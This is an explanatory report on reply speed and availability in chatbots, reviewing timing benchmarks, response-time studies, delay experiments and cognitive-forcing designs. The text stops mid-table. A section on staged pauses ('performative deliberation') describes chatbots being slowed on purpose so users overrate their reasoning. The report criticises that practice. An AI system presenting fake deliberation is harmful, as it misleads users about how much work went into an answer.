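# Constant availability and instant replies as design choices in conversational AI

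## What reply speed and availability are, and how each can be set

A conversational AI is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, one piece at a time. People use them for office work, homework and advice, and some have an ongoing personal relationship with a companion chatbot, a product made or sold for that purpose. Most of these systems answer at any hour, usually within seconds, and for about as long as the user wants. Engineering makes this speed and availability possible, but the companies that run the systems decide how much of each to offer.

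Someone who lies awake at 3 a.m. after a quarrel at work may want to talk about it. A text to a friend will probably sit unread until morning. A phone call would wake the friend, so the person has to judge whether the quarrel is worth that. If the friend does pick up, they can talk until one of them needs to sleep, and the friend may ask the next day how things went. A message to a therapist brings an automatic reply, perhaps with a crisis line number, and the conversation waits for an appointment with set start and end times. A chatbot answers almost at once without waking anyone, and the exchange goes on until the user stops writing.

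The friend, the therapist and the chatbot will also say different things, and only one of them may have met the colleague. If the person sleeps better or worse a month later, it takes some work to find out whether the timing of the replies or their content caused the change.

### Five settings behind "always on"

The phrase "always on" covers five things that a designer can set separately.

| Setting | What the designer decides | Unrestricted version | Restrained version |
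|---|---|---|---|
| Reply latency | How long the user waits for the first visible part of a reply | As short as the hardware allows | A deliberate delay, which designers add although the reply is ready |
| Availability | At what hours, and on what conditions, the system answers at all | Any hour, any user | Closed at night, or open only to some users |
| Length of use | How much a person can use it per session, day or week | No limit | A usage cap, or a break reminder that suggests stopping and lets the user carry on |
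| First contact | Who starts a conversation | The system sends proactive messages, which nobody asked for | Only the user starts |
| Ending | Whether the system ever closes a conversation | Only the user ends it | The system winds the conversation up |

Reply speed and availability can be set separately. A chatbot that takes three minutes to answer can still be available at 3 a.m., and one that answers in two seconds could be closed from midnight to six. Companies cap usage to save computing costs as well as to protect users, and users may not be able to tell which reason is behind a cap.

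Changing one setting can also change another, which makes experiments harder to interpret. For example, adding ten seconds before every reply adds ten minutes to a conversation of sixty replies. If people stop after forty replies because of the delay, both latency and length of use have changed, and a researcher who compares how people feel afterwards is measuring the combined effect.

### Where the wait comes from

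After a user presses send, the message travels over the network to a data centre, where it may queue behind other people's requests. The model then processes the conversation, including the new message, before producing its first token, which is a word or part of one. Engineers call the whole interval the time to first token.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, timed this interval for several models by sending them very long prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the fitted wait was 1.3 seconds at about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds at about 850,000. The longer prompt would fill more than a thousand pages, so an ordinary chat falls near the bottom of that range. The wait also varied between requests of the same length. Epoch AI tentatively attributes much of this variation to queueing and routing, in which case the wait depends partly on how many other people are sending requests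 at the same time.

Those measurements left out the largest source of delay, because Epoch AI had switched reasoning off. A reasoning model generates intermediate text to work through the problem before it begins the answer, and many products hide that text or show only a summary. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* separates time to first token, which can end when the first piece of reasoning arrives, from time to first answer token, which ends when the answer starts. Which measure matches the user's experience depends on what the product shows before the answer.

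*GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the same benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis, lists the wait at each of the five effort settings of OpenAI's September 2026 model, along with the model's score on a composite test of knowledge, coding and reasoning.

| Effort setting | Seconds to first answer token | Score on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 43 |
| Medium (default) | 5.91 | 52 |
| High | 36.70 | 55 |
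| Extra high | 96.50 | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.35 | 57 |

Going from low to medium adds less than three seconds and gains nine points, while going from medium to maximum adds more than three minutes and gains five. The waits are averages over test requests to OpenAI's developer interface, including some very long requests and some multi-step tasks, so a chat app would probably answer a short question sooner. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the spread shows that a single menu choice can change an exchange from something like conversation to something more like ordering a document and waiting for it.

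Waits this long had mostly disappeared from everyday chatbots before reasoning models arrived. In figures that AI Engineer (2025) published from a conference talk, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, took a median of 4.7 seconds to deliver a complete 500-token answer, while the reasoning model o4-mini at its high setting took over 40 seconds. Using tools adds further delay. *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning*, a timing study of three research systems, traces much of their delay to web search, which often took longer than anything the model itself did.

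Most chat products show the reply word by word as the model produces it. This doesn't shorten the total time, but it lets the user start reading sooner. Designers can also set the display speed. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) held it at 25 tokens per second, very roughly 100 characters per second in English, and varied only the wait for the first token. The next section discusses their experiment on chatbot delay, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*.

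Older experiments suggest that text displayed faster than people can read it can be awkward. *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* (Shneiderman, 1984) describes an experiment in which Bevan gave 24 people an on-screen lesson at several speeds. They made the most mistakes at the fastest speed, 60 characters per second, as they tried to keep up with the text. In a second experiment, Bevan filled the screen in two or three seconds. Eight people liked that best because they could read at their own pace, and eight liked it least because they felt rushed, though they knew they didn't need to hurry.

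A company can shorten the wait in the queue by buying more hardware, and the time spent reasoning by lowering the model's effort. A designer can also add a deliberate delay, during which the system does no work on the reply. All three waits can look the same on the screen, so a user has no direct way to tell whether a wait is improving the answer or was added by design.

### The classic thresholds and the tasks behind them

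A response within about 0.1 second feels instantaneous, as if the user had caused it directly. Up to about 1 second, people notice the delay but keep their flow of thought. After about 10 seconds, their attention drifts. Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, set out these thresholds in this form in 1993, and Tan and colleagues still had them in mind when they chose the 2-, 9- and 20-second waits for their experiment.

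Much of the rule goes back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, started from human conversation. He argued that when you speak to someone, you expect some response, even a grunt, within perhaps two to four seconds. A silence of more than four seconds becomes embarrassing because it suggests that communication has broken off. Miller thought people would expect the same of a terminal.

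Miller also argued that delays strain short-term memory. A person in the middle of a task has to remember the goal and the intermediate results, and forgets more of them the longer the wait. Finishing a step, which Miller called closure, frees some of that memory. Looking up a phone number and then dialling it are two such steps, and a delay between them does less harm than a delay during either. His general rule was therefore that waits of more than two seconds should come only after a closure. He also expected efficiency to fall in sudden drops as waits grew longer. Once attention has wandered, a ten-second response may be no better for some tasks than a one-minute response.

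Miller then set limits for seventeen kinds of exchange with a computer, including 0.1 second for feedback from a key press, 1 second for the next page of a text, 2 seconds for a simple lookup that the user makes often, and 15 seconds to load a program. He wrote that delays of around 15 seconds or more rule out conversation, and that the system should free the user to do something else. One of the seventeen is an early case of deliberate delay. If someone mistypes a long number, the computer should wait two seconds before showing the error message, so that the person can finish the thought first.

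He called all of these figures his "best calculated guesses" and wanted people to test them on real work. Later writers repeated the numbers more often than the caveat. A contributor to the Web Performance Calendar, a site for engineers who make web pages faster, traced the citations for the thresholds, found that they kept leading back to Miller and Nielsen, and doubted how much science supported them. Tests suggest that the limits are approximate. In a 2017 experiment with a computer mouse, which the Web Performance Calendar also discusses, people began to notice a lag at between 34 and 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. The thresholds hold up reasonably well as orders of magnitude, but they are too imprecise to determine whether a chatbot should answer in four seconds or eight.

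*The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time* (Doherty and Thadhani, 1982) contains the best-known figures supporting faster replies. At IBM, programmers completed about 180 transactions an hour (each a command and its reply) when the computer took 3 seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3. The time per transaction fell from 20 seconds to 9.7. The computer's faster response accounted for only 2.7 of the 10.3 seconds saved, and the rest came from the programmers working faster. Doherty's explanation was that people keep a short sequence of next actions in mind, and a slow computer makes them lose it and work it out again.

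IBM found similar gains among engineers laying out circuits and clerks forecasting demand for electronic parts. At a software site in Portsmouth, England, a project on a faster system took 39 percent less programmer time than planners had expected, and testers found fewer than half as many faults as in the team's previous project. The project also gave each programmer their own terminal, so speed can't explain all of the improvement. IBM also had a commercial interest in these findings because it sold larger computers.

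Two years later, Shneiderman reviewed this literature and objected that studies of programmers like these counted interactions per hour rather than work done. He found several experiments in which slower responses made people more careful. In a computer-based chemistry lesson, students averaged 11.1 wrong answers when the program responded in a third of a second and 4.7 when it took 1.25 seconds. In another experiment, four experienced users solved computational problems with average delays of 1, 4, 16 and 64 seconds. Their solution times hardly changed, because they thought more and issued fewer commands when the delays were long.

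The most instructive case for a designer is a field study of 100 telephone-company clerks who assigned equipment to new lines, a job of ten or more steps. Errors fell and then rose as the computer slowed down:

| Response time | Transactions | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 287 | 49 (17%) | 238 |
| 12 seconds | 222 | 16 (7%) | 206 |
| 24 seconds | 151 | 70 (46%) | 81 |

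The clerks made the fewest errors with a twelve-second wait but completed the most correct work with a four-second wait, and they preferred the shorter wait throughout. The best speed depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Everyone in these studies was doing a job or a set exercise with a right answer, on a machine that carried out commands. None of them was using it for company, for personal advice or to pass the time. The finding that people complete more transactions with a response time of 0.3 seconds gives an employer a reason to buy a faster machine. With a companion chatbot, more transactions only mean more use, and people disagree about whether more use benefits the user.

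### Pauses between people

Linguists have since measured the conversational timing that Miller guessed at. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that the gap between speakers' turns averages around 200 milliseconds. Preparing even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so listeners must begin planning their reply while the other person is still talking. People are quick to read meaning into longer gaps, and those of 700 milliseconds or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and then says himself that they probably won't be.

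The average gap between speakers varies by language. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a comparison of ten languages in which the mean gap after a yes-or-no question ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites newer work on 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. Speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, leave much longer silences. About half of those in their recorded conversations last more than 0.9 seconds, according to *Expanded transition spaces*.

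These figures are all for speech, so they apply most directly to voice assistants, where a two-second pause may well sound like reluctance. Customs are looser for typed messages between people, and it is usually acceptable for a friend to text back after an hour. A text chatbot that answers in three seconds is therefore slow by the standard of speech but very fast by the standard of written messages. It isn't obvious which standard its users apply.

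### Friction as a design idea

Most software design since Miller has tried to remove waits and extra steps, but a smaller tradition tries to put some of them back. In 2001, the Swedish design researchers Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström called this "slow technology", meaning technology that invites people to reflect or rest. At the time, designers mostly judged computers by how quickly they got a job done. The more recent term is "positive friction", meaning a small obstacle that designers add to make a user think or stop.

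Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, sort such obstacles along two lines. An obstacle can hold an action back or set one off, and it can serve a goal the person already has or open the person to possibilities they had not considered. They get four types:

- *Saving me from myself* helps people keep to a goal against temptation, through timeouts, waiting periods or reduced access. A daily limit that a chatbot user picks in advance would belong here.
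- *Questioning assumptions* interrupts behaviour on autopilot, as a dialog box does when it asks for confirmation. Cognitive forcing, which makes users reason for themselves before they see or accept an AI answer, comes close to this.
- *Stimulating action* pushes people towards something they find hard to begin. Chen and Schmidt mention commitment contracts, and a chatbot might suggest ringing a friend.
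- *Deprioritizing efficiency* treats the slower route as worth having for its own sake, like a supermarket lane for customers who want to chat with the cashier.

Chen and Schmidt classify types of friction but did not test whether any of them work. Some of their examples fit the classification only loosely. For instance, they count the line under ChatGPT's input box that tells users to check important information as friction of the first type, though it doesn't slow users down and they can easily ignore it. A warning changes what the system says, a waiting period changes when it replies, and a timeout changes whether the user can reach it at all. Evidence that one of these helps is therefore not evidence that the others do, even though all three are called friction.

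### What is supposed to change, and compared with what

A claim that slower or less available chatbots would be better for people is incomplete unless it specifies which setting changes, how that should affect users, and what they would have had otherwise. For example, a deliberate delay before advice might be intended to help users catch more wrong answers than they would if the same advice came immediately. A cap on daily use might give users more time with other people, or it might lead them to use a competitor's app. A chatbot that closes at midnight might improve sleep, but only for people it was keeping awake.

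Arguments about the 3 a.m. conversation most often go wrong in what they compare it with. Talking to the chatbot may be worse than an hour with a good therapist, but no therapist was available at that hour. It may be better than lying awake alone, unless the person would otherwise have fallen asleep by half past three or woken a friend who would have been glad of the call. These alternatives vary by person and by night, so closing the chatbot at the same hour could help one user and harm another. Someone who has relied on the chatbot every night for a year and finds it closed is also in a different position from someone who never had it, so a trial that gives new users access or withholds it can provide very little evidence about that person.

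## Choosing how fast the system replies

A chatbot's designer can show an answer as soon as it is ready or delay it. Traditional advice on computer response times gave little reason to delay. In several later experiments with chatbots, however, people thought more highly of an answer, or felt more as if they were dealing with a person, when they had waited for the reply. In other experiments, the wait only put people off.

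### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues recruited 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. The participants did three tasks with GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half of them created something, such as a slogan for a study platform or the missing middle of an article. The others gave advice, for instance by improving an email to a friend who wanted to leave a marketing job and become an artist. For each participant, the wait before every answer was fixed at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. During the wait the screen showed a pulsing cursor and no label such as "thinking", so any effect would come from the length of the wait.

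Participants rated the answers once, after the third task. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness ratings were also higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 (6.19), but the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, on any of six measures of workload, or on how many prompts people sent. The number of prompts did depend on the kind of task, averaging 6.2 when people were creating and 5.1 when they were advising.

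Everyone had the same model, but it wrote a new answer to whatever each person typed. WSN, New York University's student newspaper, incorrectly reported that the chatbot gave everyone the same answers. Random assignment should have spread better and worse answers evenly across the groups, but nobody compared identical texts.

Only 27 percent of the people who waited 2 seconds reported a delay, compared with 66 percent at 9 seconds and 82 percent at 20. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who reported a delay how it had affected them. About 45 percent said it had hardly affected them, and 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14 percent suspected a technical problem, including someone in the 20-second group who wondered whether their internet had cut out. Twelve people changed how they prompted, for example by putting more into each message to avoid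 another wait. Only five said they had made use of the wait, by rereading the instructions or planning their next question.

### How solid the difference is

The thoughtfulness ratings at 2 and 9 seconds differ by 0.33 points. To compare that with other effects, divide it by the spread of the ratings, pooled over the 79 people in one group and the 80 in the other:

d = (6.09 − 5.76) / √[(78 × 1.18² + 79 × 0.90²) / 157] = 0.33 / 1.05 ≈ 0.31

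The effect is modest. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped and you picked one person at random from each group, the one who waited nine seconds would give the higher rating about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wait made no difference. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect size from about zero to 0.63. Tan and colleagues used a rank-based test, which is better suited to lopsided ratings, and found a clearer result for this pair of groups (p = .008).

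The study also tested seven ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. A crude correction is to multiply each p-value by seven. This raises the overall p-value for thoughtfulness from .007 to .049, just under the usual limit of .05, and the one for usefulness from .028 to .20, well above it. The "sweet spot" around nine seconds is the weaker of the two findings because it depends mostly on usefulness.

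Another problem is that, after random assignment, Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible, because their median wait ran more than 20 percent over the assigned time. This rule is much stricter for short waits, allowing an overrun of 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group. The server could delay answers but not speed them up, so a slow connection was most likely to disqualify someone in the 2-second group. If people with slow connections also tend to be more forgiving of software, that group lost some of its most forgiving raters while the other groups kept theirs.

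The researchers do not say how many people each group lost. The final groups are almost equal in size, which suggests even losses, unless recruitment continued until each group was full. If losses were even, the 2-second group lost 21 people, and its mean would have risen only to 6.02 if all 21 had given the top mark of 7. If all 63 excluded people came from that group, they would have needed to average about 6.5 to close the gap, well above the mean of any group in the study. The exclusions may have inflated the difference, but they probably didn't create all of it. An analysis that kept every participant in their original group would be more convincing.

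### What people do when they can leave

Tan's participants had paid tasks to finish, so they had a reason to keep prompting however long they waited. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied people who could leave at any time. Their main source was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models, see the answers side by side and may vote for one. Heavy traffic sometimes slowed the answers regardless of what the visitor had asked, so the researchers could separate the effect of waiting from that of a hard question or a long answer.

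Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not win detectably more votes. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the response time. Visitors were less likely to continue after a longer wait. They normally asked a second question in 22 percent of conversations, and each doubling of the first wait lowered that by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of waits. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

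The voting result doesn't directly contradict Tan's. The French site shows both answers together once both models have started, so a visitor can't tell which model caused the initial wait or give it credit for thinking longer. A silent pause could still make an answer seem slightly more thoughtful while making people less likely to ask another question.

The same website also provided an accidental experiment on display speed. It began storing answers in March 2026 to save money. When a model had already answered a prompt, the software randomly either generated a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored one. A fresh answer took a median of 4.3 seconds to complete, while a replay filled its half of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

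Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they unfolded on the screen and when they were replayed all at once. The texts won 57 percent of those votes when they unfolded and 29 percent when they were replayed. The gap was about 19 percentage points for short answers and 48 for the longest. Voters were more likely to call the replayed version superficial or incorrect, although the words were identical. Replays looked worse beside a fresh answer that was still unfolding, but they also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays.

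Many of these prompts were simple and often repeated, such as a request for the capital of France, so the size of the penalty may differ for personal or difficult questions. Still, it is far larger than any effect Tan found for the initial wait. A team debating whether latency should be two or five seconds could easily overlook the effect of showing the whole answer in one block.

### Reply time as a social cue

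Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why timing changes what people think of an answer. One is that people carry over habits from human conversation and treat a machine's reply time as a social cue. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) tested this with a customer service chatbot in *Faster is Not Always Better*. They calculated each delay from the complexity of the user's message and of the reply, much as a human agent would take longer to read and answer a complicated question. Compared with near-instant replies, these delays made the chatbot seem more human, increased social presence and left people more satisfied.

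In speech, the same mechanism favours fast replies. Dartmouth's *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022) describes an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues altered the gaps in recorded conversations and played the clips to outside listeners. The listeners thought the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter, though nothing else in the clips had changed. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* reports a fairly weak correlation between better listening and faster replies. The effect of a pause also depends on the relationship, as the title of *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* indicates. It is unclear whether a regular user of a companion chatbot would hear a pause as a stranger's or a friend's.

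In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine computer-controlled characters in a virtual-reality shop, hotel and museum. The characters gave spoken replies after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. All six of the participants' ratings, including engagement, competence and willingness to talk to the character again, were worse at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5. Thirty-one people chose a 1.5-second character as their favourite, and 33 chose a 6.5-second character as their least favourite.

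Some of the characters filled the silence by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see". This made the 4- and 6.5-second replies seem quicker but did not reliably improve any other rating. A loading icon with a sound made no significant difference.

Much of the apparent conflict between Gnewuch's and Maslych's results comes from the medium. People leave longer gaps when they type than when they speak, so "human-like" timing means a pause in text chat and almost no pause in speech.

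### Effort read as quality

A second mechanism is the effort heuristic, the tendency to judge something by how much work seems to have gone into it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, describe an earlier experiment in which Kruger and colleagues asked people to rate two paintings by the same artist. People preferred whichever painting the researchers said had taken 18 hours over the one that had supposedly taken four.

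Efendić and colleagues asked whether the heuristic also applies to algorithms. In one study, 486 people imagined they were sales officers receiving forecasts from a colleague or from a statistical algorithm. Some forecasts arrived "immediately" and others "after a long pause". On a seven-point scale of accuracy, the colleague's forecasts scored 3.34 when fast and 4.85 when slow, while the algorithm's scored 4.91 and 4.69. People thought the slow algorithm had made more effort, but they didn't rate its forecasts as more accurate. Most of them considered forecasting difficult for a person and easy for an algorithm.

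Two smaller studies varied how hard the forecast was. When it was hard, with only one or two useful facts available, slow forecasts seemed more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, with nine or ten facts available, that advantage disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. People apparently take a slow answer to an easy question as a sign that something is wrong.

This could explain why slowness hurt Efendić's algorithm and slightly helped Tan's chatbot. People may well think that improving a delicate email is hard for a machine, and so find a pause appropriate. However, Efendić's participants only read descriptions of the delays, and they were judging a forecasting formula rather than a chatbot.

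Lavnikevich's master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (2026), tested the role of difficulty more directly. Participants saw or heard prewritten answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds. If effort explains the effect, a long wait should help the complex answers and hurt the simple ones. The averages were in the predicted direction among the 36 people who used text, but the 34 who used voice tended to believe fast answers more overall. The predicted pattern was not statistically significant in either group, and the study had too few participants to rule out an effect as small as Tan's.

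People may also need to see the effort. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Buell and Norton with simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued the service more when the site displayed its search while they waited, an effect known as the labor illusion. The display helped at every wait tested, from 10 to 60 seconds, but people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. Both findings would also fit the French voters' preference for text that unfolds. But unfolding text may simply be easier to follow, and the votes don't show which explanation is correct.

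When a chatbot shows that it is "thinking," the display is both a sign of effort and a social cue. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that users took the displayed thinking time as effort. They felt that an emotionally supportive chatbot was pausing to think about them and their needs, and thought that one presenting itself as an expert was working on a better suggestion.

### Broken expectations

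The third mechanism is a mismatch between the wait and what the user expected. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 laboratory experiment in which 202 people from a university's participant pool asked a chatbot for a better mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either within 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The delay raised social presence by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale among the roughly half of participants who had never used a chatbot, and lowered it by 0.51 among those who had.

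The results probably differed because newcomers compared the chatbot with a person typing, while experienced users had learned that chatbots answer instantly. Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who have never used a chatbot are much rarer than in 2022, so a designer today should give more weight to the result for experienced users. However, those users have since become used to reasoning models that can take minutes to reply.

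Age may matter as well. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, had 160 people in Taiwan chat with a companion chatbot over five days. It replied either instantly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were:

| Group | Satisfaction, instant | Satisfaction, delayed | Intention to use, instant | Intention to use, delayed |
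|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–23 | 4.11 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 3.43 |
| Aged 56–81 | 3.89 | 4.20 | 4.73 | 4.64 |

Wang and Lo's data suggest that older participants tolerated waits that younger ones disliked, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that older adults prefer delayed responses. With the delay, the younger group's satisfaction fell by a substantial 0.7 or so standard deviations. The older group's rose by about 0.2, which could easily be chance with 47 people in one condition and 36 in the other, and their intention to use the chatbot barely changed. Other weaknesses are that Wang and Lo give the "instant" reply time as about 3 seconds in one place and 0.1 in another, and that four characters with different personalities answered every message, unlike in most companion chatbots.

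If the problem is a mismatch with expectations, an explanation might fix it. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) added a short text justifying the chatbot's reply time and tested it on 194 people. The text increased trust and perceived transparency when replies were instant but had no effect when delays varied with the length of the answer, perhaps because only the instant replies seemed to need explaining. The benefit appeared only for instant replies, though Tan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a message such as "Analyzing your request..." builds trust during a pause.

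A fast reply can also break expectations when a human sends it. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment with customers whom a chatbot had just failed to understand. When human agents working with AI then answered unusually quickly, customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot, and their mood worsened.

### Why the results conflict

These mechanisms often operate together and can have opposite effects. A five-second pause might seem considerate in a typed conversation about a breakup, but suggest reluctance in a phone call, or a malfunction when someone has asked for the time in Tokyo. A designer would learn very little from results averaged across such cases.

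The design of the experiments also matters. In the virtual reality study, everyone met characters with all three waits, so the slow ones stood out. Each of Tan's participants experienced only one wait and had nothing in the study to compare it with. In a study of football forecasts by Efendić and colleagues, 236 people saw either only fast or only slow predictions. The fast ones scored 0.44 points higher on the first forecast. The gap grew to 0.78 points by the twelfth, mainly because scores for the slow predictions fell.

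Regular users of a chatbot have even more opportunity to notice a delay and compare it with a competitor's response time. Tan's participants typically spent 25 minutes on the whole study. A small gain in perceived thoughtfulness during that time may disappear or become a loss over months of use. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

With three mechanisms available, someone can find a plausible reason for almost any result after the fact. The theories are more convincing when researchers use them to predict a result in advance, as Efendić and colleagues did with task difficulty. For a new product, they are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how long a delay users will like.

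### Whether a staged pause deceives

If people take a pause as a sign of thought, a company can make a weak model look better by slowing it down. Users have little chance of detecting this. Tan told WSN that a designer who wanted this effect "could just make it slow", and questioned whether it would be justified. Shi and colleagues, whose work Tan's paper discusses, call this "performative deliberation", meaning hesitation or slow pacing that imitates mental effort and leads users to overestimate the system's reasoning.

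If a designer chose a nine-second delay to lead users to a false conclusion, it is a weak defence to say that a blank screen with a blinking cursor isn't a claim and that users draw their own conclusions. The defence is stronger for delays with another purpose, such as giving people time to read one message before the next arrives.

Another defence appeals to what Adar, Tan and Teevan called "benevolent deception", or misleading users slightly for their own good. Tan and colleagues note that its acceptability depends on whether a truthful alternative exists and how the deception affects trust over time. A pause meant to make answers seem thoughtful does badly by that standard, because it earns the company a better rating but only delays the user's answer. Designers could truthfully offer a mode in which the model really does spend longer on the problem.

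The delay might still help users by giving them time to think, but only five of the 140 people who noticed Tan's delays said they had used them that way. A delay added for this reason needs a design that prompts people to think during it, which the next section discusses.

It is also unclear how much harm a staged pause does. In Tan's experiment, it did not raise trust in the information and changed perceived thoughtfulness only modestly. The researchers worry that people who know little about a subject may be more easily misled, but they did not test this. Perhaps the greater harm would be to make real delays less informative. A reasoning model that takes longer may have done more work, but users can no longer learn this from the wait if other companies fake it.

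Showing users the system's real work avoids deceiving them, but they may still trust the answer too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked important information. They agreed with it 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81.3 percent when they saw a brief version. A longer version made almost no further difference.

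The French website is a harder case. Its programmers had meant to release stored answers in small pieces "to mimic real streaming behavior", but a fault cut the pauses short, which is why the replays appeared so quickly. The intended version would have looked as if a model were writing when it wasn't. But it might have helped visitors judge the text fairly, since they called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. Pacing stored text seems acceptable if the aim is to make it readable and the interface doesn't claim that the answer is new.

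A useful test of a delay is whether it would still work if users knew the reason for it. A slower display that makes text easier to read would pass, as would a slower pace that the user has chosen. A pause meant to suggest thought would probably fail. Delays need particular care in companion chatbots, because a user may take a pause as a sign that the chatbot is thinking about them personally.

### A procedure for setting latency

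1. **Measure the real waits.** Record the time to the first visible part of the reply and the time to the complete answer, including the slowest cases. On the French website, most of the lost follow-up questions came from the slowest fifth of waits, so fixing those may help more than a small improvement in the average.

2. **Start with no deliberate delay.** Anyone who wants to add one should be able to name the benefit to the user. A higher thoughtfulness rating isn't enough.

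3. **Choose a starting point for the task and medium.** The values below are judgements based on the experiments above, and none of them is a precise threshold.

| Situation | Starting point | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Aim for 1.5 seconds or less; if the wait will reach about 4 seconds, use a brief spoken acknowledgement | Maslych and colleagues found that longer waits hurt every rating, while natural fillers made them seem shorter |
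| Typed lookup or simple request | Reply as soon as possible | Slow answers to easy questions can look less accurate |
| Typed advice or drafting | Accept up to about 10 seconds if the model needs it | Tan and colleagues found no loss in ratings at 9 seconds |
| Typed companionship | Reply promptly and let the user choose a slower pace | Younger adults disliked long delays, and the evidence that older adults prefer them is weak |
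| Work that takes 20 seconds or more | Show what the system is doing and let the user do something else | Some of Tan's participants began to suspect a fault at 20 seconds |

4. **Let users adjust it.** Age and experience are poor guides to what a particular person wants, and guessing them from someone's messages would be intrusive. A choice between a quick answer and a more careful one is easier to understand, provided that the careful option really does more work.

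5. **Set the display speed separately.** Show long answers progressively, including stored ones. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than they would normally read. Users who only want to copy the result should be able to skip to the end.

6. **Describe the wait truthfully.** Use "searching" only while the system is searching. If the request is in a queue, say that it is. If the product adds a delay on purpose, explain why in a place where users will see it, and let them turn it off.

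7. **Try the setting with real users for several weeks.** Assign people to different waits at random and keep everyone in their original group for the analysis, even if the system sometimes misses its target. Look at whether they finish what they came to do and whether they can spot wrong answers, as well as at their ratings. A fall in follow-up questions is ambiguous by itself, since people may have given up or may already have what they need.

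## Holding back an answer so that the user thinks first

Tan's participants had up to twenty seconds to think before each answer arrived, but hardly any of them used the time. They saw no prompt to do so, and they had already handed the problem over when they pressed send. A designer can instead have the user make a guess, choose an option or write a first attempt before seeing the answer. The wait then ends when the user completes the task, which may take a confident user five seconds, rather than when a timer runs out.

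Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that fits. In software, it is mainly meant to reduce overreliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't check its content, although designers had hoped that explanations would help people catch more of an AI's mistakes.

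### Three ways to delay a suggestion

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with photographs of meals. For each photo, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and swap it for one with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

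The experiment compared six conditions, and each of the 199 participants worked under one or two of them. One condition had no AI. Two showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these added a warning when the AI was unsure. The other three held the suggestion back:

- *On demand:* the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- *Update:* the participant decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the decision.
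- *Wait:* the screen showed "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The researchers expected people to read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it, or if it contradicted a choice they had just made. They thought the 30-second wait would give people time to form a guess and then check it against the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion held back |
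|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
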